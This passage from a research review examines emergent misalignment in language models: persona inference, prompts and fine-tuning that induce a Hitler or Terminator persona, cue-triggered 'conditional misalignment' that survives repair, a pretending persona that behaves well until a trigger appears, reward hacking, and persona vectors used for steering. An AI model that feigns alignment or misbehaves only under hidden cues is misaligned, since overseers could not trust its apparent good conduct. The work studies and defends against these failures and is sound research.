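Researchers can count examples more easily in a prompt than in fine-tuning, because they can add one at a time without changing the network's weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's survey of earlier work, Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that examples in a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without fine-tuning. Misalignment rates were 2% to 17% with bad examples from medicine and security, and 0% with insecure code.

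Bigelow and colleagues developed a formula for how a persona's probability changes with the number of examples in the prompt. Under the simplest Bayesian rule, every example that fits the persona adds the same amount to its log odds. In language models, however, the error in predicting the next example tends to fall as a power of the number already seen. Bigelow's team therefore assumed that the nth example adds only A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately AN^(1−α)/(1−α). Writing γ for A/(1−α) and L₀ for the log prior odds, we get

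log odds = L₀ + γN^(1−α)

The persona becomes more likely than not once this expression passes zero, which happens at

N* = (−L₀/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a persona starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, α is 0.4 and γ is 2.36. The invented figures give this curve:

| Examples in the prompt | Log odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 3 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50% |
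| 10 | +2.5 | 92% |
| 15 | +5.1 | 99% |

The log odds rise gradually, and by less with each example. The probability follows an S-shaped curve because it barely moves when the log odds are far from zero, so behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in the evidence. The prior also matters more because later examples count for less. Making the persona a thousand times rarer doubles its initial disadvantage in log odds, which raises the number of examples needed from 6 to 19. If every example counted equally, the number would rise only to 12.

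The formula's predicted crossover points in Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Bigelow's team also shifted the curves by steering, or adding a fixed direction to the network's internal activity. Moderate steering added a constant to the log odds, as if the prior had changed, and this changed the number of examples needed. Under very strong steering this pattern broke down, and the model answered yes or no at random. The researchers fitted four constants to average behaviour in each setting and considered only two alternatives, the persona and everything else. A good fit therefore supports the description of how evidence accumulates more than it supports any particular list of personas.

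### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Harmless examples can also change the persona. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put questions about a person's life into the prompt, with answers in the first person. The answers all fitted Adolf Hitler but did not name him. They included facts such as his birthplace near the German border, his favourite music and his daily habits. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time, and its answers followed the S-shaped curve.

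The researchers also asked the model five questions from the emergent misalignment tests, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. As the model took on Hitler's identity, its average alignment score on these questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with Hitler's views, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score stayed above 70.

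Each fact has little to do with morality, but together they point to a person whom the pretraining text describes at length. The inference account explains this result well. Copying of harmful content would be a much harder explanation to support, since the prompt contained none. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* likewise reports that models act on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context.

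The figure of six facts doesn't hold for every persona, though. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, repeated the procedure in Llama 3.3 70B with ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona in 0% of answers after two facts, 10% after six, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. Results varied widely between personas. With 32 facts, the model adopted some famous characters in 80% to 100% of its answers and some obscure ones in none. The average can rise slowly even if the curve for each persona rises steeply, so these results don't refute the S-shape. They do suggest that fame, and with it perhaps the prior, strongly affects how many facts are needed.

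One example came closest to being enough in a test based on the *Terminator* films, where the machine that arrives in 1984 is a killer and the one that arrives in 1995 is a protector. Berczi and Kim's team used examples and questions marked with a year. After one example, GPT-4.1 took on the killer's identity in about 44% of its answers to questions set in 1984, and with more examples the figure levelled off at 70% to 79%. For questions set in 1995, the figure stayed between about 2% and 8%. One example can therefore have a large effect on a prompted model when it points to a very familiar character and the question contains a further clue. The effect was weaker in Llama, which reached only about 30% on the 1984 questions, after 32 examples.

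### Counter-evidence, and where nothing happened

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether opposing examples could cancel the persona. They used ordinary answers from an AI assistant, such as one saying that it wears no glasses because it has no physical form. Putting these examples in a prompt slowed the shift towards Hitler and could also undo some of the effects of fine-tuning. After two passes over 90 Hitler facts, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, and opposing examples in the prompt restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified itself as Hitler 99% of the time, and opposing examples restored only 14%.

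The last three passes contained no new facts, so only gradient training, in which repetition counts, predicts that the prompt would have a larger gap to close. In the early versions, the first four to eight opposing examples made the Hitler persona more likely, which fits less well. Berczi and Kim's team suspect that the question-and-answer format at first triggered the persona because it resembled the training data, and that the content of the answers began to matter only later.

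These opposing examples also differ from the good examples in the argument about pretenders, because Hitler would never say that he is an AI without a body. Each such answer is therefore strong evidence against the persona, so the success of these examples doesn't show that good behaviour can easily rule out a pretender.

Opposing examples can also fail if they lack the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler persona only when a question carried a special tag. Opposing examples with the tag reduced the persona's rate on tagged questions from 60% to 0%, but opposing examples without the tag raised it to 72%. The break-even formula assumes that good and bad examples count towards a single total, so it fails if the model keeps separate totals for different kinds of prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, for instance, mixing harmful fish recipes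 with good recipes for other dishes limited the misbehaviour to prompts with related cues.

Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names in the prompt had essentially no effect on the model's persona. Berczi and Kim's team suggest that these facts do not point to a coherent character who is prominent in the pretraining text. That cannot be the whole explanation for the bird names, because Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on them and it behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century.

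The earlier bird example assumed a likelihood ratio of 50 per name, so three names were enough under exact Bayes. But 90 names in a prompt were not enough, which shows that the assumed ratio was far too high for prompted models. The model may treat the names as examples of a narrow task, giving old names for birds, which doesn't require a Victorian author.

### From prompts to training

Berczi and Kim's team propose that fine-tuning and prompting each add to the same log odds, on top of the prior from earlier training. The partial reversal of the Hitler persona supports this, and so do the tagged personas, which the researchers could create by either method. But they have not yet fitted one curve to both kinds of evidence, so the proposal is untested as a quantitative law.

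Researchers have produced broad effects by fine-tuning models on old bird names and on insecure code, but not by putting these examples in a prompt. This is evidence against simply converting the number of examples needed in a prompt into the number needed for fine-tuning. The examples are of the same kind, so the learning procedure must account for much of the difference. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that a prompted model relies on what earlier training taught it about reading examples. Fine-tuning, however, can keep changing the network for as long as the developer continues.

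The resulting personas may also differ in depth. In a reply to a reader, Berczi and colleagues reported that early experiments suggested prompted personas were usually role-play, while fine-tuned ones went deeper. Sturgeon and colleagues found differences even among fine-tuned personas. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical character, and it then answered as the character about 98% of the time. But when challenged on a false belief from the character's era, it defended the belief only 14% of the time. A copy that developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice defended false claims 56% of the time, even though only 6% of its answers on the usual test were misaligned.

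Training the historical characters with the same method and number of examples as the misaligned model did not close the gap. So two models can receive equal amounts of training and still differ in how firmly they hold to what the new persona says. The S-shaped curve measures how often a persona appears, and the number of examples at its midpoint is a poor indicator of how deeply the model has changed.

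## What good examples do to a sound model and to a misaligned one

The inference account predicts that good examples should do little for a model that already behaves well, because a good persona and one that only pretends to be good would both give them. A model that misbehaves openly should improve quickly, because an openly bad persona would rarely give good answers. But good examples should not fully fix the model if some of its misbehaviour comes from a pretending persona that misbehaves only under certain cues.

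### Weak evidence or no room to improve

The three-persona assistant gives a bad answer 1.34% of the time, and a purely genuine one would still do so 0.1% of the time, so good training cannot lower the rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If an experiment on such a model finds almost no improvement, the good examples may have been weak evidence, or the model may have had little room to improve (a ceiling effect). Distinguishing between these explanations requires a model with many faults.

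In gradient training, good examples have little effect only on a model that already gives them a high probability, as a sound model does. If 90% of a misaligned model's answers are bad, a good example changes it nine times as much as a bad one.

The calculation changes again if the pretender responds to a cue. Suppose it behaves exactly like the genuine persona, except that 80% of its answers are bad when the conversation turns to fishing. A good answer on any other subject has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even ten thousand of them don't change the odds. A good answer about fishing favours the genuine persona by about 5 to 1 (0.999/0.2). Good examples therefore help rule out this pretender only if they contain the cue, however many there are.

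### Narrow good training on models with faults

The Harvard bioethics experiment left room for improvement, but the small model's higher alignment score on environmental policy is weak evidence of better character. Small models often lose track of the question, and a judge may rate a more focused answer higher on alignment as well as coherence. The model's coherence score also rose, from 81.8 to 84.9. In a companion test, the same model trained on its own answers to 6,000 everyday prompts, such as how to work a quotation into a research paper, and its alignment score on Betley's questions rose from 76.6 to 87.9. Most of those prompts had nothing to do with ethics, and the model had written the answers itself, so the training data is very unlikely to have pointed to a kinder persona.

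*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* started with a much less safe model, a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the harmful requests in the test. The researchers fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had produced the safe responses by criticising and rewriting harmful ones according to one of four sets of principles, or constitutions. These were based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, and subordination to human authority.

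To test how far the improvement spread, the researchers removed any harassment examples that also concerned weapons, and any examples of illegal acts that also concerned misinformation. They tested the copies on the missing categories and on harmful requests in general. Even the worst of the eight narrowly trained copies had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's. Copies trained on a broad range of categories did even better.

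The size of the effect fits the gradient version of the account. A helpful-only assistant hardly ever refuses a request, so each refusal is strong evidence against that persona. But the model could also produce this result by learning to refuse more often, without a wider change in character. The researchers therefore asked each copy whether it agreed with statements from a set of 360, such as one about following moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Narrow training on consequentialist responses made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty. Training on duty-based responses had the opposite effect. Neither a habit of refusing nor a generic "good assistant" persona would explain that difference. The results were less clear for the subordinate constitution, and the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics. Some of the agreement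 may also reflect moral vocabulary picked up from the rewritten responses.

In June 2026, OpenAI obtained broad gains in a more realistic setting. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks from outside the training data, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

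Those conversations covered twelve subjects, so to test a narrower set the researchers trained another model with the 5% drawn from health alone. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, and 14 of the gains were significant. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Good behaviour had spread from medical conversations to code, just as bad behaviour had spread from insecure code to advice about marriage.

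This counts against the simple claim that good training barely spreads, but not against the argument about likelihoods, because the training answers were far from routine. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and in the rewarded answer the assistant withdraws the claim because it cannot verify it. A careless assistant, or one eager to please, would be much less likely to answer that way. The comparison model also had many faults. It scored 0.41 out of 1 on new conversations about the same traits, and trait training raised this to 0.61. In the health experiment, the gain was 26 points on the coding evaluation just described but only 4 on alignment questions where the comparison model already scored 0.94. On another test of general misalignment, the rise from 0.84 to 0.88 could have been due to chance.

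In one control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven. The room for improvement was the same in both cases, so a ceiling cannot explain the difference. We would expect this difference if careful and careless assistants are about equally likely to be helpful in the ordinary sense, because helpfulness would then be weak evidence of carefulness.

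The comparison with fine-tuning on good examples is imperfect. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's low-scoring answers less probable and its high-scoring answers more probable, so the training includes evidence from failures. Most of the benchmarks also measure visible behaviour, which a misaligned model that pretends well could get right.

Trying to push the models back towards bad behaviour is a better test of why they score well. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped responding to prompts.

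The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a model without the earlier training. Its score on general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model, so it had learned to give bad medical advice with much less damage elsewhere. In gradient training, this could happen if the bad persona started with less weight, since a rarer persona grows more slowly at first. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that personas can be more or less deeply entrenched and that reinforcement learning may entrench good ones. However, the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, so any long training might offer the same protection.

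### Repairing a misaligned model

A small number of good examples can realign a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and continued training it on secure code. About 120 secure examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar number of correct answers about health lowered the score to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

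Exact Bayesian updating correctly predicts the direction of this change but is far off on its speed. In the three-persona example, each bad answer raises the log odds (natural log) of the openly bad persona over the genuine one by 6.7, and each good answer lowers them by 1.6, so offsetting 6,000 bad examples would take about 25,000 good ones. Discounting similar examples doesn't help if the discount applies equally to good and bad ones, because the ratio stays at about four good examples for each bad one. But Wang's team used only one good example for every 50 bad ones.

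The prediction for the feigning persona is even further off. Restoring the original odds between the genuine and feigning personas would take about 78 good examples per bad one, or roughly 470,000 in total. A model repaired with far fewer should still be feigning and give bad answers about 5% of the time. The measured rates were 0.1% and 0.5%, which rules out a dominant feigning persona with a 5% rate, unless it gives bad answers only in situations the test left out.

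Gradient training better explains the speed of the recovery. Its updates shrink as the model gets better at predicting the training data, so reversing the effect of thousands of similar bad examples needn't take as many good ones. The insecure-code model also still gave ordinary answers to most ordinary questions, so the good examples had only a partial change to reverse.

The repair was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some remained above their original level after 180 training steps. The copy repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the copy repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another subject mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while those from the same subject also undo the original habit.

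*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about such speeds. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice, using paired answers to the same 6,000 questions. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even through a second phase of risky advice, so a few good examples seemed to have made it immune to the bad ones.

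The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared, and they could misalign and repair the model repeatedly. They state in their abstract that rapid repair also largely disappears after this control, but their detailed results still show the model realigning quickly with matched lengths. Length clearly affected how well the repair lasted, although its effect on the speed of repair is less certain.

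A calculation based only on the morality of the answers would miss the effect of length, which isn't obviously evidence of good intentions. Longer answers contain more text to learn from, and they may also be closer to the model's ordinary style. *An Emergent Mirage* doesn't establish which of these mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* objects that *An Emergent Mirage*'s wider case against emergent misalignment lacks an intervention with a matched control. That objection is fair, but good and bad examples should still match in length before anyone compares their strength.

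### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

So far, the tests for whether a misaligned model has been repaired have mostly used ordinary questions. A model that pretends to be aligned until it sees a certain cue would pass them. *Conditional misalignment* tested for such cues after three common remedies: diluting bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

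In the simplest case of dilution, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the bored user was on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make money fast in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions too.

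The researchers then mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless chat. Their cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. The table shows the results for this remedy and two of the others.

| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
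|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Python template | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Python template | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Python template | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Python template | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Python template | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
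| Hitler facts with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

The 90% mixture is especially hard to explain with a single set of persona weights. Under such an account, nine bad examples for every good one should have made the openly bad persona dominant, yet the model looked almost fully aligned on ordinary questions. The chat data resembled those questions and the code did not, so the model could fit both kinds of data by behaving differently in each setting. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code produced some misalignment under the Python prompt. The misalignment rate on individual questions did not always rise with the share of insecure code. When asked for its one wish, GPT-4o was sometimes more misaligned after training on an intermediate mixture than on one with more insecure code.

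Training on good chat afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was close to zero without the cue and only 0.41% with it, and the remaining misalignment appeared on only two of the eight questions. A different set of good conversations gave a similar result for GPT-4o, and some misalignment also persisted in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The remaining misalignment is real but small, so calling it "hidden misalignment" without giving the rate would be misleading.

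Inoculation left less predictable triggers for misalignment. The researchers repeated Tan's inoculation of GPT-4.1 against insecure code, and the model again behaved well without a system prompt. But it gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or told it not to worry about offending people. Those prompts had no such effect on the original model or on copies trained on secure code. Part of the inoculated model's misbehaviour seems to depend on having a system prompt that describes its character, not only on the word "malicious".

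The effect was stronger with the Hitler persona. The training data contained 90 biographical facts, marked by a special formatting instruction, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the test question had the same formatting. The researchers then trained copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of these copies rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many cases.

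Results varied greatly between training runs. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person of the twentieth century might, left far fewer cues that brought back the persona, all of them close paraphrases of the prompt. So the wording of an inoculation prompt can determine which cues still trigger the misbehaviour, and knowing the prompt's meaning is not enough to predict which ones will.

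Some changes to inoculation reduced the problem. Training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers roughly halved the misalignment under the original prompt, as described earlier. In DeepSeek-V3.1, conditional misalignment was also higher when the model found the training answers less probable, as we would expect if surprising examples change a model more. Misalignment was lower when another model had written out its reasoning before each deliberately wrong answer. Training DeepSeek on both the reasoning and the answers gave a misalignment rate of 3.1% under the inoculation prompt, compared with 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same data and 18.4% when the wrong answers were written without any reasoning. The reasoning often gives an innocent motive, such as the user's wish for a wrong answer, so it may act as a further explanation of the behaviour.

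The pattern also appears outside small fine-tuning experiments. MacDiarmid's team at Anthropic took models that had learned to hack rewards and applied RLHF with chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat questions, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

### Cues without any good examples for contrast

In the diluted datasets, good and bad examples came in different settings, which could teach the model where to misbehave. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed that contrast by training three open models only on harmful medical advice. Every user message ended with an instruction to place the answer between start and end tags.

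The models still gave misaligned answers almost only when the cue was present. Qwen2.5-14B gave them 22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0.0% of the time without it. The rates were 13.0% and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 12.2% and 1.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Adding good medical advice without tags made little difference. When the harmful advice had no tags, the models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time.

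The separation was weaker for other subjects. Qwen trained on risky financial advice was misaligned 40% of the time with the cue and 16% of the time without it. Saxena suggests that ideas about investment and risk are part of so much general knowledge that a model cannot easily confine bad financial advice. This explanation is plausible but untested, and other differences between the datasets might account for the gap.

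It is hard to explain these results by saying that training exposed a character who only pretends to be good. The training examples were all bad and gave no sign that their author behaved well at other times. An exact Bayesian choosing among characters with fixed habits should therefore have settled on the openly bad persona, which misbehaves everywhere. But the models' developers had already trained them to behave well on ordinary prompts without tags. That earlier training provided a contrast, so the new training could add an exception for tagged prompts and leave their other behaviour unchanged.

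Saxena describes the cue as semantic because reworded instructions also worked. Two paraphrases produced rates of 11.2% and 10.0% in Qwen, about half the 21.8% for the original wording in that test. In another experiment, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and a test prompt about quacking like a duck worked even better than the original. But the paraphrases all kept the tags and the alternative prompts all mentioned a duck, so these results show only that the cue need not match exactly, not that its meaning is what matters. In the Hitler experiment, a prompt with the opposite meaning but some of the same words could revive the persona, which is evidence against the semantic explanation.

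Good training data can also create a cue that makes misaligned answers more likely. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause emergent misalignment. But a small 2026 experiment found some misalignment after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the same 10,000 good chats that *Conditional misalignment* had used for repair. Qwen's software had automatically added a line identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, to every training example. In the first of three training runs, the model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with that line and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model's rate was 0% in both cases, and the other two runs gave similar results.

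This is a small effect with several possible causes. The line also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, and the gap shrank from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points when the count included incoherent answers. Nearly all of the gap came from 18 new questions asking for practical advice, and on the standard eight it was 0.04 points. The final answer in each chat came from GPT-4.1, but earlier turns came from an older dataset and may have included some harmful replies. Alternatively, the extra training may have undone some of Qwen's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues similarly found that training GPT-4o on harmless text written by people made it mildly incoherent and misaligned within 5 to 10 steps.

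Either way, the experiment weakens the inference from a cue that triggers bad behaviour to a hidden misaligned persona. A harmless line that accompanied every training example became a weak trigger, although nobody had trained the model on a dataset of bad behaviour. Studies of repair therefore also need a control in which a sound model receives the same good data, since the repair itself could cause some of the remaining misalignment.

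### A hidden pretender or a habit tied to context

A model with a feigning persona can look identical to one with a context-dependent habit, because both behave well until a cue appears. But a feigning persona with bad aims would wait for an opportunity, such as a chance to do harm unobserved, while a habit would be triggered by cues that resemble the training data. The cues in these experiments were Python templates, fishing trips, tags and ducks. All of them resemble the training data, and none makes misbehaviour more useful or harder to detect, which favours context-dependence.

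The effect of good chats on misbehaviour under a cue also helps to distinguish the pretender from the extended mixture used earlier for inoculation prompts. If the pretender behaved perfectly without the cue, ordinary good chats would be no evidence against it, and its behaviour with the cue should not change. In the extended mixture, the log odds of a bad persona are u, plus an extra v when the cue is present. Good chats lower u, so they should reduce misbehaviour by about the same amount in log odds with and without the cue.

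The GPT-4o figures in *Conditional misalignment* allow a rough check. Training on insecure code alone gave misalignment rates of about 20% on ordinary questions and 65% on prompts that evoke coding. After 10,000 good chats, the rates were about 0.04% and 0.41%. If we treat these rates as persona weights, the log odds fell by 6.4 without the coding cue and by 6.1 with it. The study also gives a final rate of 0.1% without the cue, which would make the first fall 5.5. The coding prompts also differed between the two measurements, so the close match may be partly luck. But misbehaviour under the cue clearly fell a long way, which would not have happened with a perfect pretender.

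The same calculation shows why mixing good examples with the bad leaves more misalignment than training on good examples afterwards. The cue adds about 2.0 to the log odds in the model trained on insecure code alone, and at least 4.4 in the 90% mixture. Mixed training repeatedly rewards the model for distinguishing code from chat, so v grows. Good chats given afterwards mainly lower u, because the training data no longer includes code that would raise it.

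Something like a persona still seems necessary to explain what happens once the cue appears. Learning only to poison fish recipes would not explain why a model gives bad advice to a bored user on a fishing trip. *Conditional misalignment* describes the results as "conditional personas", broad characters that particular prompts bring out. This is compatible with the mixture formula if the weights depend on the prompt, but harder to reconcile with a single hidden character that persists through every conversation and chooses when to reveal itself.

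A more direct test would be to train a model to misbehave under two cues, fishing conversations and Python templates, and then repair it with good examples about fishing only. If a single pretender produces the misbehaviour under both cues, good behaviour under one should be evidence against it in every context, and misbehaviour should decline about as much in Python templates as in fishing conversations. If the model has learned a separate adjustment for each context, most of the misbehaviour in Python templates should remain. None of these experiments included this test.

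## Whether a persona variable exists inside the model

For persona inference to explain emergent misalignment, the mixture formula is not enough. The network should also contain a variable that represents what kind of character is speaking. This variable should exist before the harmful fine-tuning and affect answers on every subject, and the fine-tuning should change its value. Researchers can look for it because they can read and alter the numbers a network computes as it writes.

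### Persona vectors and persona features

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen2.5-14B the list has 5,120 entries, so we can treat it as a point in 5,120-dimensional space. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further the point lies along the direction for cruelty, the crueller the text tends to be.

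One way to find a direction is to compare two sets of activations. Chen and colleagues did this for character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. Researchers tell a model to be evil, then tell it to be harmless, and collect its answers to the same questions. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or lack the requested trait. The persona vector is

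v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

where h̄₊ is the average activation over the evil answers and h̄₋ the average over the harmless ones. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations. If this makes the answers more evil, the direction influences behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. Chen's team also reported, according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, that the further fine-tuning shifted a model along such a vector, the more strongly the model showed the trait.

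This method can find only the traits that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids that limit. It is a second network trained to rebuild the activations, each as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Because so few of these directions, or features, are active at once, many respond to something recognisable. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

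Wang and colleagues built a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o from its activations on pretraining text. They measured which features became more active on their 44 test questions after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that give a model a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and steering misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

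Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic lines in fan fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features more, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. GPT-4o seems to represent several ways of being a bad assistant, but none of the ten features clearly represents a character who hides bad aims behind good behaviour. This evidence therefore supports the feigning persona much less than the openly bad one.

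Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models. About one in five of the features they picked by hand as likely causes produced misalignment when steered. A single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tuned copy. Features drawn at random from the same pool did almost nothing. However, the features that fine-tuning had raised most were not the most effective for steering, and in two models the feature that best caused misalignment failed to remove it reliably from fine-tuned copies. Steering therefore shows that a feature can produce misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning produced it through that feature.

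### Whether the representation comes first

Wang's team trained its autoencoder on pretraining text, which suggests that the toxic persona existed before the model was trained on the bad data. Moskvoretskii's team checked the timing directly, using 17 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B from different points in pretraining. Vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy became usable after about 0.22% of pretraining. Even the rough vectors from very early versions could steer the finished chat model. The cosine similarity between the earliest usable vectors and the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

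Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used a different test for a common origin in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They took a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% with random directions. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if each fine-tuning run creates its own representation of misconduct.

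### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a July 2026 study of Qwen2.5-14B, provides the strongest evidence that fine-tuning depends on an existing representation. The evidence comes from extracting the representation before any harmful fine-tuning and then intervening on it.

The extraction controlled for wording more tightly than ordinary persona vectors do. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then read that answer twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The answer's wording was identical both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this for many answers gave four main directions of difference, which span a four-dimensional subspace, for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sport.

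The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 657 times the overlap expected by chance. A similar procedure for writing style produced its own shared subspace, and about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside it, so tone alone does not explain the persona subspace.

The study then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, so the model could not use those directions. In separate tests, it removed the subspace only after training, or added it to a model with no harmful training.

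| Intervention | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, in rising doses | 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. Another check tested whether damage to the model's ordinary assistant character explained the result. The persona subspace partly overlaps a known direction for that character, but removing only the non-overlapping part still reduced misalignment to zero.

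Removing the subspace after training was much less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace may therefore matter more for learning to misbehave than for misbehaving afterwards, or the later intervention may be weaker. Blocking weight changes along the subspace while leaving the activations alone had almost no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without the block). Fine-tuning can evidently alter how the model uses the persona directions without changing the weights along them.

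The misalignment rate's fall to zero is hard to interpret, mainly because the model also lost the skill it was trained on. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, the model scored 0.90 for giving such advice on the subject of its training. When the subspace was removed during training, it scored 0.00. The result would have been convincing if the model had still given bad advice on that subject without the behavior spreading further. Instead, the model may have lost a bad persona, or it may have lost the ability to learn bad advice of any kind. The skill score and the misalignment rate come from the same alignment ratings, so comparing them can't settle which happened. The study also covers only one model and one fine-tuning method, and the model had already had assistant training, so the results don't show whether pretraining created the subspace.

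### Intent in the first training step

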